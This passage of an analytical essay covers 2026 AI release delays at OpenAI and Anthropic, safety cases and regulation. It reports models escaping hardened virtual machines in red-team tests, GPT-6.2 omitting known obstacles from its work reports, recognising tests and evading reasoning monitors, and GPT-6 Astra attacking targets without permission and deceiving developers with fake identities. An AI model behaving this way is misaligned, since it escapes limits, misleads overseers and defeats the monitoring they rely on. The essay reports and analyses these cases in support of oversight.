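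OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the announcement, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those used in the aviation industry. OpenAI called its own guidelines early and said it was still working on a framework "to codify these practices".

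OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This training delay is more closely linked to a written requirement, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards, though the Hugging Face break-in would have been reason enough to stop.

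### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, for a better model.

Many of the published changes concern the systems around OpenAI's models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published in October, describes stronger isolation for models in training. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The company then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

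OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, sorts the safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model. During internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese press summary, reports that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop the output of research systems within 35 seconds of giving the order.

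These substantial improvements address the summer's break-in fairly directly, but they don't explain why GPT-6.2 was fit for release when GPT-6.1 was not. An offline training environment can stop a deceptive model from reaching other people's computers during training, but it doesn't make the model more honest with customers afterwards.

OpenAI had said it would keep the base model of GPT-6.1 and work on the failings that had stopped the release, so GPT-6.2 probably shares that base, with different training on top. OpenAI abandoned the GPT-6.1 version but kept most of what had gone into it, which may be why the news reports disagreed. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, while CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model.

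*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites comparisons from the November card that measure GPT-6.2 against GPT-6 Astra, not against the model OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a mild form of the deception that had counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refused. Mowshowitz thought this made up for only part of the lost resistance.

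If GPT-6.1 behaved clearly worse than GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 behaves about as well as GPT-6, then in practice OpenAI may have required only that a new model behave no worse than the one already on sale. That is a sensible minimum, but a low one if the model on sale behaves badly. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets without permission in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

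GPT-6.2 may also behave worse than GPT-6 despite similar scores, because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises three-quarters of them, they will measure 2.5%, and the successor will look twice as safe. GPT-6.2 was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so OpenAI could rely less on those monitors to catch misbehaviour that the tests missed.

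OpenAI was open about these problems and also acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for the admission but doubted that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

### Can a company end a voluntary delay at will?

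The delays are evidence that safety standards can constrain a company in practice, whatever its policy says. OpenAI gave up a launch the day before DevDay, its developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Anthropic postponed launches within days of selling shares to the public. In both cases, the company held the product back because tests or reviews had found a particular weakness. Anthropic's case is also linked to ASL-3, since classifiers it first built to meet a written requirement are now a condition for releasing its next models.

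Pressure from staff could keep such a standard in force without a rule. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Amodei described a related pressure from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this usually did some good, but worried that candidates might cite a practice just to show that they would fit in.

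Outsiders cannot tell when the delays should end, because Anthropic has not said how good the classifiers must be. It could resume releases after a large or small improvement and say the classifiers now meet its standard. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. This promise is broader than any in the current RSP, but he did not specify a test for it or name anyone outside Anthropic who would decide.

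Competition could also shorten the delays. CyberScoop interpreted Amodei as suggesting that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that the pause was partly meant to persuade others to slow down. If competitors don't slow down, Anthropic will have the same reason to end the pause that it gave in February for dropping its promise to pause.

Under another of its new measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary limit is roughly a sixth to a quarter of that, which is a starting point for judging how much the company will sacrifice alone. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might grow.

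It is also unclear how much the delays have cost so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to AP figures collected in Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. Shareholders did not obviously treat the delay as a loss, although other news that day may have contributed to the rise, including an essay in which OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In September, by contrast, Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

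Holding back a model voluntarily, as companies did in most of these cases, is stronger evidence of real concern than obeying a rule, but weaker evidence that the rules have any force. The November pause therefore supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act without a binding commitment, but does little to show that the commitments themselves work.

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one making it, because its competitors have strong incentives to release models that are just as dangerous. One reader replied that only the company that made the model could decide not to release it. They can both be right, since a developer can always withhold its model and the dispute is about whether it should be free to release one without anyone else's agreement.

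Amodei now proposes that government regulators be allowed to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This closely resembles the commitment Anthropic removed from the RSP in February, except that it would apply to every leading developer and Anthropic could not amend it. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this approach to limiting computing power because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Anthropic once made a similar argument for the RSP.

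Until such a law exists, how Anthropic ends its pause will be better evidence than how it began. Outsiders could tell whether the safeguards were ready if the company published a standard for the classifiers before testing them and let its embedded evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, check the result. Keeping to that standard after a competitor released a stronger model would be even more convincing.
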